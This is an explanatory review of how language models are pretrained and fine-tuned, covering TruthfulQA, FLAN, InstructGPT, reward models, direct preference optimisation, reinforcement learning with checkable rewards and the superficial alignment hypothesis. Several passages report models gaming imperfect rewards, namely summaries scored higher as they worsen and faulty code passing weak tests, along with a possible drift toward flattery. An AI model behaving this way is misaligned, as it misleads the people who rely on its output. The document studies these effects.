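If models learn to reproduce likely text, a better predictor could be worse at a task whose likely answer is wrong. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people answer falsely because of a superstition or misconception. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model replied only that you smash a mirror, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. The theorem about unavoidable false statements assumes training text without errors, but here the model repeats an error in its training text.

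The best model, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, gave true answers to 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. The largest model in a family was generally the least truthful. In one family, it was 17% less truthful than a model one-sixtieth its size.

Larger models scored worse partly because the scoring counts "No comment" as truthful, and small models often gave uninformative answers that contained nothing false. But larger models also did worse when they only had to choose between true and false answers, although no model did significantly better than random guessing on that task. Larger models did better on questions with the same form that didn't involve a misconception, so the wording of the questions was not the main problem.

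The selection of questions also worked against the largest GPT-3. Lin and colleagues tested their first questions on it and dropped those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then wrote the other 380 using what they had learned. This makes the model's low score hard to interpret, but larger models also scored lower in families that weren't used to select questions.

Ian McKenzie and colleagues ran the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest that began in 2022, to find more tasks on which larger models do worse. They published 11. In one, models had to repeat a sentence with a typing error, but they often corrected it. In another, they had to finish a well-known saying with an unusual word, but larger models were more likely to give the usual ending.

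Many of these declines reversed in larger models. Jason Wei and colleagues tested Google's PaLM models, which had up to 540 billion parameters, on the 11 tasks. As model size increased, performance on six tasks fell and then rose again, while on four it kept falling. This is compatible with the Bayesian argument. Larger models estimate more accurately which text is likely, which can hurt performance at first, but with enough size they become good enough at the task that this no longer matters.

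The trend on TruthfulQA also weakened. Lin and colleagues found that newer models with additions such as web search or instruction tuning did better, though still far worse than the person tested. Among Meta's Llama 2 base models, released in 2023, the larger ones more often gave answers that were both true and informative. But larger models are more informative anyway, which raises their scores on this measure, and the questions had been public for two years, so they could have been in the training text.

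### Familiarity, tokens and tools

People also do better with familiar material. They read likely sentences more easily, and they often take "The mother gave the candle the daughter" to mean that the daughter received the candle. McCoy and colleagues expect that people would make the "owl" mistake too. They think likelihood would affect people less overall, because a person can follow a rule deliberately. But they didn't give people the same tests, so their results don't show that the bias is unique to language models. Someone who uses a model to decode or copy unusual text still has to allow for the bias.

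Splitting words into tokens is a more direct challenge, because a model receives "here" as one or more tokens, not four letters. McCoy and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a spelling test of 1,000 single-token words, and both spelled at least 99.8% correctly. They concede that spelling may still be harder for a model to use during another task. That could lower all the cipher scores, but it doesn't easily explain the gap between likely and unlikely sentences, since each replacement word had as many letters and tokens as the original. Reversing the order of the words in a sentence doesn't involve letters, and GPT-4's accuracy still fell from 97% on likely sentences to 53% on unlikely ones.

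Tools remove many of these errors in practice. A few lines of code can decode any shift cipher, and McCoy and colleagues noticed that a version of GPT-4 that could run code did much better on their tasks. They regard this as support for their view, since the improvement came from giving the work to something other than a text predictor. The cipher scores are therefore a poor guide to how well an assistant that writes and runs programs would do. Code helps less with tasks such as translating a deliberately strange sentence, which no simple program can do correctly. McCoy and colleagues left such practical tasks for later work.

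## How fine-tuning turns a text predictor into an assistant

Ouyang and colleagues asked GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. The model wrote three more story requests, including one about a schoolchild with an imaginary friend. When they asked it what a list in a short program was for, it wrote four possible answers labelled A to D and stopped. Both replies are reasonable predictions of what text comes next, because a story request may appear in a list of writing exercises and a question about code may appear in a multiple-choice test.

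The team chose these prompts to illustrate the problem, and GPT-3 answered the question about code roughly half the time. But other base models fail in similar ways. Google's LaMDA-PT, asked to translate "The dog runs" into French, continued with "The dog runs after the cat". Fortune (2022) reported that GPT-3, asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, might write similar requests instead of an explanation.

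Ouyang and colleagues called next-word prediction "only a proxy" for what people want from a model, because predicting a web page is a different objective from following instructions. They took a pretrained model and trained it further, first on example responses and then on people's judgements of its own responses.

### Instruction tuning

Instruction tuning applies the pretraining loss to requests $x$ paired with good responses $y$, and developers usually count only the tokens of the response:

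$$L_{\text{tune}}(\theta)=-\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log p_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}),$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the response. Counting the request as well would also train the model to write requests, which the base model already did when asked for the frog story. After enough examples, the most likely text after a request is a response to it. The model is still predicting text, but the text now comes from a source in which people get answers.

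Collecting examples of everything users might ask for would be impractical, so fine-tuning on instructions is useful only if the model learns to follow kinds of instructions it was not trained on. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, using LaMDA-PT, a model with 137 billion parameters. They sorted 62 existing datasets into 12 types of task and wrote ten instructions for each dataset, such as "Please translate this sentence to French". They called the tuned model FLAN.

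The researchers tested FLAN on translation using a version tuned without translation data, and they did the same for each of the other task types they tested. They also left out closely related tasks. For example, the version they tested on whether one sentence follows from another was not tuned on recognising paraphrases.

FLAN beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model received solved examples. For this comparison, FLAN was given the best instruction for each dataset, chosen on separate questions. The table shows some of the scores, but FLAN's are averaged over the different instructions. Translation scores are in BLEU, and the rest are percentages.

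| Test, without solved examples | LaMDA-PT (before tuning) | FLAN (after tuning) | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| French to English | 7.2 | 35.5 | 21.2 |
| SST-2, sentiment of film reviews | 51.0 | 92.6 | 71.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 41.8 | 77.4 | 57.6 |
| Natural Questions | 3.2 | 18.6 | 14.6 |
| Story Cloze | 79.5 | 92.2 | 83.2 |
| WinoGrande | 68.3 | 67.3 | 70.2 |

Much of the gain came from making the task clear. With five solved examples in the prompt, the untuned model, LaMDA-PT, scored 34.7 on translation and 92.3% on SST-2, almost the same as FLAN scored with no examples. LaMDA-PT could therefore already do these tasks, and tuning let a plain instruction replace the examples. On Story Cloze, ten examples raised LaMDA-PT's score only to 83.7%, so tuning did more there than replace examples. Part of that difference may be due to the prompts, because FLAN's listed the possible answers and LaMDA-PT's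 followed GPT-3's format.

Tuning did not help much when the test already looked like ordinary text. Of seven tests that asked a model to complete a sentence or passage, FLAN beat LaMDA-PT on only three. Wei and colleagues conclude that instructions are largely redundant when the task is the same as the pretraining objective. This fits the idea that instruction tuning mainly corrects a mismatch between requests and web text, since these tests didn't have that mismatch.

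"Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners" tested whether the instructions mattered or whether practice on many tasks was enough. Across four held-out types of task, FLAN, which was fine-tuned with instructions, averaged 55.2. A model fine-tuned on the same inputs and outputs without instructions averaged 37.3, and one given the names of the task and dataset instead of instructions averaged 46.6. Training on more types of task generally improved results on new types.

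In models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, tuning made performance on the held-out tasks worse. Wei and colleagues suggest that learning roughly 40 tasks used up the small models' capacity. Even the full-size FLAN failed at some simple requests, such as returning the second word of a sentence. When told to answer a question in Danish, it translated the question into Danish instead.

### Academic tasks and customers' requests

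FLAN's held-out tasks were new to the model, but they were still academic tests. To compare this kind of data with the requests OpenAI's customers sent, Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from FLAN's collection, and separately on responses that contractors had written to about 13,000 prompts. Some of these prompts came from customers, and the contractors made up the others. Contractors rated the FLAN-trained model slightly lower on customers' requests than the model trained on contractors' responses.

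Academic datasets favour tasks that a program can mark, such as classification, while customers mostly asked for open-ended writing and brainstorming. Instruction tuning can therefore correct the data mismatch only to the extent that its examples resemble what users ask for.

Training on the contractors' examples also showed that prediction loss can be misleading during tuning. The team made 16 passes through the examples. The model's loss on held-out examples began to rise after the first pass, which would normally be a reason to stop. But people preferred the responses of models trained for longer, so the team used a model of human preferences, instead of the loss, to choose which version to keep.

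### Comparisons and the reward model

Even with ideal requests, training on example responses has limits. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, point out that the loss does not distinguish an invented fact from a harmless choice between synonyms. Training also pushes the model to assign probability to the poor responses among its examples. And because training uses teacher forcing, where the model predicts each token from the example's preceding text, the model can still go wrong when it continues from its own text.

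Preference training instead starts from responses the model has written. People see two responses to the same request and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, then learns to predict their choices. It is usually a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, $r(x,y)$, for a response $y$ to a request $x$.

The difference between two rewards determines the estimated probability that a person will prefer response $y_w$ to response $y_l$:

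$$P(y_w \text{ preferred})=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The reward model's loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's choice. If one response scores 2 points higher than another, the reward model gives an 88% chance that people will prefer it. The loss is 0.13 if they do and 2.13 if they don't. Pretraining uses the same kind of loss, but the reward model predicts a person's judgement instead of the next token.

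Ouyang and colleagues asked contractors to rank between four and nine responses to the same request. A ranking of nine responses gives 36 pairs to compare. When the team treated these pairs as separate training examples, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data, because pairs from the same ranking are so similar. The team solved this by processing all the pairs for a request together.

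Reward models can only be as consistent as the people whose preferences they are trained on. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. In a test that split the contractors into groups, reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by contractors whose data they were trained on and 69.6% of those made by the held-out group. So the models learned preferences that these contractors shared, but much of the mismatch between predictions and choices came from disagreement among the contractors.

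### Reward minus a penalty

The language model then writes responses to new requests, and reinforcement learning makes highly rewarded responses more likely. If the reward were the only objective, the model could move towards strange text that the reward model happens to overrate. Stiennon and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for moving away from the model they started with:

$$R(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)}.$$

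Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{start}}$ is the model before preference training, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. In both OpenAI projects, the starting model had already learned from example responses, so the penalty kept the new model close to an instruction-tuned model rather than the base model. The penalty also keeps the model from putting all its probability on one response.

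*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the exact solution to this problem. The best possible model has

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose there are only two possible replies, and the starting model gives the helpful one a probability of 10% and the unhelpful one 90%. The helpful reply has a reward of 5, the unhelpful one has 0, and $\beta$ is 1. The helpful reply's weight is $0.1\times e^5$, or 14.84, and the other's is 0.9. After dividing by their sum, the helpful reply has a probability of about 94%.

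The helpful reply's probability stops at 94% because the penalty grows as the model moves further from its starting point. At 94%, the reward minus the penalty is 2.76 for every reply, so shifting more probability to the helpful one would gain nothing. With $\beta$ at 0.5, the helpful reply would reach 99.96%, and with $\beta$ at 5, only 23%.

The starting probability still matters. If the helpful reply had started with a probability of one in a million, the same reward would raise it to only about 0.015%. A starting probability of zero would stay at zero whatever the reward, because the formula multiplies by it. A real model rarely gives any text a probability of exactly zero, but reinforcement learning trains on responses the model writes. A response too rare to appear during training can gain probability only indirectly, when the model learns from responses that resemble it.

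The formula describes the best possible result, which training may not reach. Ouyang and colleagues used a $\beta$ of 0.02, so a reward advantage of 5 would multiply the odds of the helpful reply by $e^{250}$, a number with 109 digits. Their training used only about 256,000 responses, so it presumably fell far short of that increase.

Preference training can also do without a separate reward model. Rearranging the solution gives each reward in terms of the two models' probabilities:

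$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The term with $Z$ is the same for both responses to a request, so it cancels when they are compared. A developer can therefore put the remaining term into the preference formula and train the language model directly on people's choices, a method called direct preference optimisation. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced the method, reports results similar to or better than those of existing reinforcement-learning methods, with almost no tuning of the settings. The paper leaves open how well the method works on requests unlike those in training. In its basic form, the method learns from a fixed set of response pairs, so it doesn't correct the mismatch of procedure as directly as training on the model's own new responses does.

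### Learning to summarise from feedback

Stiennon and colleagues tested preference training on Reddit posts that included the writer's own short summary. They collected about 65,000 comparisons between summaries, then asked people to choose between a model's summary and the writer's own.

A 1.3-billion-parameter model was trained first to imitate human-written summaries and then on people's preferences. People preferred its summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times as large, trained only to imitate, the figure was 43%. A model that imitated perfectly would score about 50%, because its summaries would be as good as the human-written ones on average.

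Some of the improvement came from the models learning to write longer summaries, which can cover more of the post. Length explained about a third of the lead that the larger preference-trained model, with 6.7 billion parameters, had over a model of the same size trained only on the posters' own summaries. People still preferred its summaries to the posters' about 65% of the time after a correction for length. It also wrote good summaries of news articles, although its summarisation training had used only Reddit posts.

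The study tested whether more likely summaries were better. When people compared two summaries from the preference-trained models, they preferred the one with the higher probability under the imitation-trained model no more than half the time, which is no better than guessing. Using a larger imitation-trained model did not reliably help. The reward models predicted people's preferences 62% of the time.

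The reward model was still an imperfect measure. In one experiment, the researchers trained models with weaker and weaker penalties for moving away from the starting model. As the models moved further away, their summaries first improved and then got worse, but the reward model's predicted scores kept rising. The reward model was also biased towards length. When people had improved a summary by making it shorter, the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored the improved version higher only 62.6% of the time, while human judges preferred it 76.4% of the time.

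The comparisons took thousands of hours of paid work, and Stiennon and colleagues could not afford to collect an equal amount of carefully written summaries to train a model to imitate. The trial therefore shows that preference training on good comparisons beats imitation of ordinary Reddit summaries, but not how much of the advantage would remain against imitation of summaries written with equal care.

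### InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues applied the same method to general requests. The resulting InstructGPT models used the GPT-3 design in three sizes. Contractors preferred the responses of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on requests from customers whose data the team had kept out of training.

Contractors preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. Much of GPT-3's disadvantage could have come from continuing requests as if they were documents, so the researchers also gave it a prompt with examples to make it follow instructions. Two of them had each spent an hour looking for the best prompt. The contractors still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time. Instruction tuning alone gave results between those of the prompted GPT-3 and InstructGPT, so both instruction tuning and the training stage after it helped.

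Contractors who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as those who had, so the preference did not simply reflect the model's ability to please its own trainers. The results were also similar on requests that customers had written for GPT-3. But none of the contractors had written those requests, so they had to guess what the customers wanted.

The models also learned to do more than the tasks in their training. InstructGPT could answer questions about code and follow instructions in other languages, even though more than 96% of the training data was English and very little was about code. When asked in French for a story about a frog, for example, it began one in French. However, it sometimes replied in English to instructions in other languages.

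Other improvements were smaller or more limited. On tasks such as summarising, where the response should use only information in the request, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Its gains on TruthfulQA were small, and the 1.3-billion-parameter version did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when told to be respectful, about the same number without that instruction, and many more when told to be toxic. The training had made it better at following instructions, including harmful ones.

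Some mistakes came from the training itself. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT accepted the premise and listed theories. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this kind of mistake arose because few training requests contained a false premise. When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT said that no one could accurately predict the result. They trace this kind of mistake to their own instructions, which told contractors to reward humility about uncertain claims. A reward learned from people's choices may similarly favour flattery if people tend to choose responses that agree with them.

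Preference training also lowered the models' scores on some tests on which GPT-3 had done well, including the reading tests SQuAD and DROP, HellaSwag, and French-to-English translation. The team called this decline an "alignment tax". Increasing the penalty for diverging from the starting model did not fully restore the SQuAD and DROP scores, and it greatly reduced the reward.

Mixing ordinary pretraining text back into the training worked better. The full objective became

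$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)}\right]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\text{pretraining}}\big[\log\pi(z)\big],$$

where $z$ is a piece of pretraining text and $\gamma$ sets the weight of the new term, which is next-token prediction again. This reduced the losses on all the affected tests and raised HellaSwag above GPT-3's score, without making contractors like the responses less. InstructGPT still did worse than GPT-3 on DROP, on a version of SQuAD and on translation.

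The whole procedure took far less computation than pretraining. Instruction tuning of the largest model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days (one petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations per second for a day) and reinforcement learning took 60, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) argues that so little training can teach a model few new abilities and mostly "unlocks" abilities that were hard to reach with prompts. The FLAN translation results fit this account, but the small amount of computation is only indirect evidence of how much fine-tuning changes a model.

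### Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards

A program can judge responses to tasks such as mathematics and code, so a developer doesn't need people or a reward model to judge them. In reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, the model attempts many of these tasks, and training makes the attempts that pass more likely.

Suppose a model writes eight solutions to a problem and two are correct. Each correct solution gets a reward of 1 and each wrong one gets 0, so the average reward is 0.25. A common approach subtracts this average from each reward, which leaves a weight $A$ of 0.75 for a correct solution and −0.25 for a wrong one. Training then raises the probability of every token in the correct solutions and lowers it for the tokens in the wrong ones.

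The calculation is very close to the one in pretraining. Ignoring constants, the two methods change the parameters in these directions:

$$\text{pretraining: }\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t}),\qquad \text{checkable rewards: }A(y)\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y_t\mid q,\,y_{<t}).$$

In pretraining, $x$ is an existing text, and every token in it counts as correct. With checkable rewards, $y$ is the model's own solution to a problem $q$, and $A(y)$ depends on whether the solution passed. *Stop Thinking of LLMs as Next-Token Predictors* (McGoldrick, 2026) makes the same comparison with two short programs. The pretraining program makes tokens more likely because they appeared in the data, and the reinforcement learning program does so because they were part of a successful attempt.

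Rewarding correct answers changes the objective, since a correct answer gets the same reward whether its wording is familiar or unusual. It also removes the mismatch between how the model is trained and how it is used, because the model practises continuing from its own text. The reward doesn't depend on how the model reaches the answer, so the model can learn to write out long reasoning, check it and start again if that leads to more correct answers.

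If all eight solutions are wrong, the average and every weight are 0, so the model learns nothing from that problem. A model with a 20% chance of solving the problem on each attempt will succeed at least once in eight attempts 83% of the time, but a model with a 1% chance will do so only 8% of the time. This is why Clay and colleagues' models struggled to learn a film quotation when they almost never produced it and only the full quotation earned a reward.

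A checkable reward can also go to faulty work. A solution that reaches the right number through two errors that cancel out gets the full reward, and training makes both errors more likely. A program can pass a weak set of tests without working properly. The method works only for tasks with clear answers, which leaves out most open-ended writing and brainstorming.

By 2026 the method had become a standard part of training. McGoldrick describes it as a key part of modern post-training, and Mellum2's developers used it immediately after instruction tuning. In 2024, OpenAI's o1, which was trained with reinforcement learning to reason in writing, had far outperformed GPT-4 on rare tasks, although the two models differed in other ways too.

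### Does "next-token predictor" still describe these models?

McGoldrick accepts that the label "next-token predictor" "isn't wrong" for a trained assistant, which still produces one token at a time, and that a base model does behave as one. But McGoldrick objects that the label describes only the form of the output and leaves out what the later training has put into it.

McGoldrick compares two chess programs. One was trained on grandmasters' games and plays the move a grandmaster would most likely make. The other has searched every possible game and plays the move most likely to win. Both produce one move at a time, but it would be odd to call the second a next-move predictor, because it isn't predicting what anyone will play. On this view, a language model trained on the results of its own attempts is more like the second program.

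The comparison exaggerates the difference. A language model starts from what it learned by prediction and tries responses to which it already assigns a fairly high probability, rather than exploring every possible text. A closer comparison is a program that first learns to predict grandmasters' moves and then adjusts its play according to which games it wins. It may come to play moves that no grandmaster would, but what it learned from grandmasters' moves affects which moves it ever tries.

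The formula for preference training supports the label in a similar way, because the starting probabilities remain in the solution. If two replies have equal rewards and one was four times as likely as the other before training, it will still be four times as likely in the best possible model. When rewards are equal, the model's choice still depends on what it learned by predicting text. The same applies to checkable rewards with a penalty for moving away from the starting model, since every correct solution gets the same reward.

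Behavioural evidence also supports keeping the label "text predictor" as a partial explanation. In McCoy and colleagues' cipher tests, o1 still decoded likely sentences much better than unlikely ones, as someone who thought of it as a text predictor would have expected. That person might also have expected a large gap between common and rare tasks, but this gap had almost disappeared. The results concern a model from 2024 and don't isolate the effect of pretraining.

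Part of the dispute is about the word "predict". In one sense, any model that assigns probabilities to the next token predicts it, however it was trained. In another sense, a prediction is an estimate of what comes next in some existing text, and its accuracy can be measured. Preference training can make a model much less accurate in this second sense while making it a more useful assistant. In the earlier example with two replies, if the unhelpful reply really follows the request 90% of the time on the web, the starting model's average loss on those replies is 0.33 nats. After preference training, the model gives that reply a probability of only 6%, and its loss on the same text rises to 2.58 nats.

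The label "text predictor" is therefore accurate for how these models produce text and for how base models learn, but it doesn't describe the whole objective of a model trained on rewards. Such training can still include prediction. InstructGPT learned from rewards for its own responses and, at the same time, from predicting the next token in pretraining text.

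## Comparisons of models before and after fine-tuning

Researchers can test OpenAI's suggestion that fine-tuning mostly unlocks existing abilities by comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version. Both versions have the same pretraining, so any difference between them comes from the later training or from how the researcher tests them. If the base model can do a task when given a suitable prompt, fine-tuning has made an existing ability easier to use. If no prompt works, fine-tuning may have added the ability.

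### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The best-known form of this idea is the superficial alignment hypothesis, proposed in *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023). The hypothesis is that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which of the formats in its pretraining text to use when talking to people. If this is right, a small set of examples should be enough for the later training.

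"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" describes a model, LIMA, made by fine-tuning LLaMA, a Meta base model with 65 billion parameters, on 1,000 pairs of requests and responses, with no preference training. The researchers chose 750 of the pairs from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, wrote 200 themselves and took 50 from an existing dataset. The requests varied widely, but the responses all had a similar style. Paid workers then compared LIMA with other assistants on 300 new requests. They judged LIMA's response equal or better 43% of the time against GPT-4, 58% against Google's Bard and 65% against an OpenAI model trained on human feedback. LIMA also tended to beat a copy of the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

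In tests on a smaller model, Zhou and colleagues found that training on better responses and more varied requests improved the results, while adding more examples of the same kind might not. Like Ouyang and colleagues, they found that loss on held-out text was a poor guide to the quality of responses, so they chose by hand which version of the model to keep.

The experiment shows that 1,000 good examples can turn a strong base model into a usable assistant, but it is weaker evidence that later training adds nothing else. The workers preferred GPT-4's response 57% of the time, and most of the requests were open-ended, so style could strongly affect the ratings. LIMA was also less reliable with harmful requests, for which it had only 13 training examples. It responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive requests and did worse when the harmful intent was implicit.

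*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) reports that a base model can perform strongly without fine-tuning if the prompt contains suitable examples.

### Training on responses alone

An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, left the requests out of the fine-tuning data. Ordinary instruction tuning raises $\log p(y\mid x)$, the log-probability of a response $y$ given a request $x$. Their method, response tuning, raises only $\log p(y)$, and the only text before the response is a marker that opens the assistant's turn. After tuning, the model receives requests as usual. Since response tuning never pairs a request with a response, the model must have learned to connect them in pretraining, for example from questions and answers on web forums.

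When a 9-billion-parameter model was trained on responses without the requests, people rated about 90% of its responses as acceptable. The figure was 84% for a 2-billion-parameter model trained the same way. Base models rarely produced a valid response. When the training responses included refusals, the models learned to refuse unsafe requests nearly as often as models trained on requests paired with responses.

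Including the requests in the training data still helped. In direct comparisons judged by GPT-4, the response-tuned 9-billion-parameter model beat its instruction-tuned counterpart 40% of the time. When a request contained several requirements, Llama-3.1-8B met 69% of them after response tuning and 77% after instruction tuning. Response tuning also teaches a model something about how responses relate to requests, because some responses reveal the request. One of the paper's examples begins by offering to help plan a three-day trip to Paris.

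An and colleagues also gave standard tests to Llama-3.1-8B before and after training it on the same set of responses, with and without the requests. The scores are percentages, and the prompts for GSM8K included eight solved examples.

| Test | Base model | Response tuning | Instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 63.4 | 56.9 | 59.8 |
| GSM8K | 55.7 | 43.6 | 51.0 |
| ARC | 66.3 | 60.6 | 58.5 |
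| HellaSwag | 60.0 | 56.2 | 55.4 |
| PIQA | 80.1 | 74.9 | 75.4 |
| OpenBookQA | 33.6 | 32.2 | 37.4 |

Instruction tuning made the model far more useful as an assistant but lowered five of its six test scores. This result fits the hypothesis well, at least for this kind of general-purpose training data.

### Gains that grow with more data

Fine-tuning on a particular skill, by contrast, can keep raising scores as examples are added. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned base models from the Llama and Mistral families on up to about 10,000 examples of mathematics, coding, instruction following or multi-step questions. Scores rose roughly as $D^{1/b}$, where $D$ is the number of examples and $b$ is a constant fitted to each model and task. If $b$ were 5, ten times as many examples would multiply the score by about 1.6. This trend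 can't continue indefinitely, because accuracy can't exceed 100%.

They also sorted the models' mistakes on mathematics and multi-step questions by type. Formatting errors had mostly disappeared after 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning errors kept falling as the training set grew.

They trained one copy of Llama-3-8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 school mathematics problems. On new problems from GSM8K, the LIMA copy got 14.7% right and the mathematics copy got 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared the two copies' responses, it preferred the LIMA copy's 84.4% of the time and the mathematics copy's 0.24%. The original evidence for the hypothesis came from preference comparisons of this kind, which can evidently favor a chatty style over a correct answer.

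However, rising scores don't prove that training added an ability. In tests by An and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B, an untuned model from almost the same family, solved 55.7% of GSM8K problems with eight solved examples in its prompt, more than Llama-3-8B solved after training on 1,000 problems. Much of the improvement Raghavendra and colleagues measured could therefore come from the model getting better at using what it had already learned without needing examples.

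*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) tries to make the hypothesis precise by defining a task's complexity as the length in bytes of the shortest program that reaches a given score. It then examines how much shorter that program becomes if it can call a pretrained model. A prompt of 200 plain characters adds only about 200 bytes to the program. For mathematics, translation and instruction following, programs of a few kilobytes were enough to get strong performance from pretrained models.

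Checkpoints saved during training showed that pretraining made strong performance possible, but often only with programs of megabytes to gigabytes, far more than a prompt could hold. After post-training, a program of less than a kilobyte was enough. By this measure, pretraining supplies most of what a task requires, but making it accessible through a short request may still take a lot of information.

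### Does reinforcement learning go beyond the base model?

Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis because it can greatly raise scores on difficult problems. In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University asked whether base models could already solve those problems given enough attempts. They compared base models with their reinforcement-trained versions on mathematics, code and visual reasoning, using pass@k, the share of problems solved within k attempts.

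Yue and colleagues compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them with dozens or hundreds of attempts. The base models could also solve nearly every problem that their trained versions could. The researchers concluded that current reinforcement learning methods make a model produce its existing solutions more often without giving it new ones, and that they narrow the range of problems it can solve. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions did extend that range.

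An example shows how both scores can be right. Suppose a base model solves an easy problem on 30% of attempts and a hard one on 1%, and training changes those rates to 90% and 0.05%.

| | Base model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average score with 1 attempt | 15.5% | 45% |
| Average score with 256 attempts | 96% | 56% |

The fine-tuned model is much better for someone who wants one answer, but it now usually fails to solve the hard problem even in 256 attempts.

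One objection is that many attempts can turn up a right answer by luck. Answers on AIME, an American mathematics competition used in these tests, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Later in 2025, Xumeng Wen and colleagues replied with a stricter count, which accepted an attempt only if its answer was right and another model judged its reasoning correct. On that count, a fine-tuned 32-billion-parameter model stayed ahead of its base model on AIME problems even at 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues had read some of the base models' solutions to the hardest problems and found valid reasoning for most of those problems, but they could check only a few. The stricter count covers far more attempts, but the model judging the reasoning can make mistakes.

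Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia, also in 2025, argued that the earlier training runs had been too short and too narrow. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles. The trained model solved some puzzles that the starting model had failed on every attempt. The gains were largest where the starting model was weakest. On some mathematics tests, the share of problems solved at least once in many attempts barely rose or even fell. The starting model had already been trained on a stronger model's written reasoning, so it wasn't a pure base model.

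Part of the disagreement is about what counts as having an ability. A language model gives almost any text some probability, so with unlimited attempts a base model could solve nearly everything. If it finds a proof once in a million attempts, 256 attempts will almost certainly miss it, and training that raises the rate to one in two gives users something they didn't have before. The results of Yue and colleagues are good evidence that many training runs of that period mostly made models more reliable at producing solutions they could already find. They don't show that the method can do no more than this, because a model's probabilities change as it trains, so it can sample and build on solutions it has only just learned to produce.

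In *What makes Reasoning Models Different?*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared models one token at a time, as *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* had done with instruction-tuned models. They had a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model write solutions, then checked how often smaller models would have chosen the same next token. Disagreement between an instruction-tuned model and its base model faded as a response went on, but disagreement between the reasoning model and the smaller models without reasoning training fell to about 20% of tokens, then rose to about 30% and stayed there. Li and colleagues infer that reasoning is less superficial than instruction following.

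The smaller models had only 1.5 billion parameters, so size could explain some of the gap. But a reasoning model of the same size agreed closely with the large one throughout, which suggests that the training mattered more. Most of the disagreement came at the start of sentences, in words such as "wait", "perhaps" and "alternatively". Writing "wait" can lead a model to check its work, so it isn't clear whether these differences are in style or ability.

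### What a model represents and what it answers

A low score can't show whether a model lacks the information or fails to use it. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) used probes to examine six open base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and their post-trained versions. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property of a text from a model's internal numbers. If the probe works on new texts, those numbers contain the information, whether or not the model uses it.

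The first task was to judge whether a German text was by a person or an AI. The texts were short chat messages, newspaper passages and textbook summaries, each with human and AI versions. For every text, Laubrock measured how strongly the model favoured the answer "AI" over "human". Let $A$ be the share of pairs, one AI text and one human text, in which the AI text gets the stronger preference for "AI". A guesser would score 50%. The paper reports sensitivity,

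$$d'=\sqrt2\,\Phi^{-1}(A),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, so that 0 is chance and a negative value means the model ranks the texts the wrong way round.

Converted back to $A$, a typical probe scored about 83% on the chats, 97% on the newspaper passages and over 99% on the textbook summaries. The models' own answers were much worse, and post-training usually made them worse still. These are some of the scores in percent, with the same prompt before and after:

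| Model | Texts | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | Textbook summaries | 88 | 68 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Newspaper passages | 63 | 41 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | Textbook summaries | 62 | 49 |
| Qwen3 8B | Newspaper passages | 40 | 24 |
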